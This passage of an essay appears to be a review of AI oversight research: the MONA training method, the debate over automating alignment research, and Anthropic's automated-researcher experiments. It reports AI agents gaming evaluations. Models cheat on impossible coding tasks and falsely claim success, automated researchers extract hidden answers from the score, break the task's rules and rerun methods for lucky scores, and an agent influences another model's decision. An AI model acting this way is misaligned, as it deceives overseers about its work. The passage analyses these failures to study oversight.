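An overseer has to judge both whether the agent did a step correctly and whether it was the right step to take. In programming, both checks can be cheap. Suppose an agent is building a program that imports customer records, and its next step is to write a function that reads dates. A test suite can check the function on 200 dates in ten seconds. The overseer can then run the import on 1,000 old records to see whether the function was worth writing. If 300 of them failed because of their dates before the function was added and only 5 fail now, it was worth writing. Neither check depends on what the agent does later, and together they cost a few cents. The step's score will be roughly accurate as long as the old records resemble the new ones.

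Now suppose an agent is studying a drug that slows tumours in mice, and proposes a $40,000 experiment to test whether the treated mice simply eat less. A biologist can read the plan in an hour, for $100, and judge whether it has enough mice and a suitable control group. Whether this is the right experiment depends on what it will find. If loss of appetite explains the effect, the laboratory can cancel $200,000 of planned work on how the drug attacks cancer cells. If p is the probability of that, the expected benefit is

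p × $200,000 − $40,000.

A biologist who puts p at 30% would score the step at +$20,000, and one who puts it at 10% would score it at −$20,000. Two experts could easily differ by that much, and their scores would train the agent in opposite directions.

Running the experiment wouldn't show who was right, because something with a 10% chance sometimes happens. It would take about 20 experiments of this kind, costing $800,000, to tell with reasonable confidence whether such ideas work 30% of the time or 10%. Dividing the project into smaller steps doesn't help much either. Checking that the agent weighed the mice's food correctly is easier than checking a whole experiment, but the value of weighing the food still depends on the rest of the plan.

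The overseer could instead wait for the result and reward the proposal if it turned out well, but each score would then cost $40,000 and take weeks. Waiting could also bring back the incentive that MONA removes. If the same agent later analyses the data, training will favour proposals that leave room for a favourable analysis. An independent laboratory would make this harder, although the agent in the loan experiment learned to influence another model's decision. It is safer to train the overseer on the results of old projects that the agent had no part in.

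Training also needs many scores. A million forecasts at $100 each would cost $100 million, so developers would probably train an AI overseer on far fewer expert forecasts. The overseer's mistakes would then add to the experts'. And since MONA still rewards approval, an agent could learn to write proposals that sound more promising than they are. This is hardest to notice when the overseer has only the proposal to judge by.

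MONA also has a drawback when the overseer is honest and competent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An expert overseer would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an AI trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, and in early 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

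### The dispute over automating alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. If AI could do this research, the research might keep pace with the development of more capable systems, but people would have to decide whether to trust the results.

Leike (2023) argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including alignment research. For example, people can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one. Like Paul Christiano, Leike expects AI to help by pointing out flaws that people can then confirm. He imagines people first training AI on tasks they can judge unaided, then using it to help them judge harder tasks, and so on.

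Leike also says the main difficulty is knowing when to trust an assistant on work that nobody can judge directly. He suggests measuring progress by planting a flaw in an answer, then randomly giving reviewers the original or the flawed version, with or without AI help. In a related study of summaries, people found more flaws when they had AI-written critiques.

John Wentworth, whose halting-program example came up earlier, replies that the properties that matter most are often hard to check. A buyer can easily see that a chair has a back and no sharp edges, but can still get a sore neck hours later if the chair, desk and screen are badly placed. Because people adjust their posture without noticing, the buyer may not work out why. Wentworth similarly expects AI to deliver alignment research with all the properties people can check, but thinks these won't include everything needed for safety.

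The best reply to Wentworth is that delegating work to AI should be compared with people doing the work themselves. A buyer who can't spot a bad chair probably can't design a good one, and researchers who can't recognise a sound alignment proposal from an AI will also struggle to recognise one from a colleague. This is a good argument against relying on people alone, but it doesn't show that the AI's research is safe to use. Colleagues' mistakes are mostly honest, whereas training an AI on reviewers' approval selects for mistakes that reviewers miss.

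In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a score for honesty. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers argue about what an experiment means but can run another one. Conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to plan for, can't be tested this way before people have to act on it, and people have often failed to settle such questions by argument. Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work, for example by running thousands of experiments on how well AI assistants help reviewers.

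Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that the empirical work is enough on its own. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it misbehaves. They study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much these reveal and how to combine the evidence. Ten papers that all find a system safe add little to one another if they rest on the same doubtful assumption, just like replications that follow the same faulty protocol. Papers by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

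This could go wrong even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. People can catch most such behaviour today because they know the tasks are impossible.

Leike would answer that nobody has to get everything right at once. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that safeguards can evolve along with the models. That has been reasonable so far, because failures in released models have been noticeable and survivable. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a later system whose first serious failure would be neither noticeable nor survivable, and experience with today's models provides little evidence about such a failure. Carlsmith's order of work still seems the most sensible, since better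 methods of evaluation would help whoever is right. But judging safety from experiments will need human attention for longer than the experiments themselves.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment that Anthropic announced in April 2026. It tested ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgements, a problem similar to the one people may one day face in supervising AI more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on data about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

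Not all of the methods worked on other data and models. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the team tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the model gained half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects it applied the method badly, but also says the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

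The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden correct answers. On the programming data, where they were supposed to rely on the weak model's judgements, they ran the code to see whether it worked.

Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to produce them, which supports Leike's view, although they expect future ideas to be harder to verify. Their experience also suggests that research steps are harder to score in advance. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. An overseer with the same expectations would have rewarded some of the wrong steps and discouraged some of the right ones.

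In August, Anthropic published a larger experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor before a separate program scored it. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Those methods also did better than no treatment in nearly all audits in which another AI model invented situations to provoke the behaviour.

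On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while methods proposed by six human safety researchers closed 20% on average. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The humans also could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made more than 150 attempts. But other agents that started from the humans' ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so expert judgement about the first step added little when a quick score was available.

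The check for side effects was weak because it used so few test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the models' general abilities, but a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

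The agents' methods may also help with much larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its audit score to 65%, against 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise scores on this same kind of audit, so the result may overstate the gain. Nobody tested whether the gain would last through further training on other tasks.

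All of this research tries to improve a measurable score, and Carlsmith expected that kind to be the easiest to automate. We can learn little from it about conceptual work or tasks that call for judgement, like METR's. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, which is close to Wentworth's objection. Other failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Five agents can try 150 methods in two days when each method takes about half an hour to train. If every test took five days, the same search would take 150 days.
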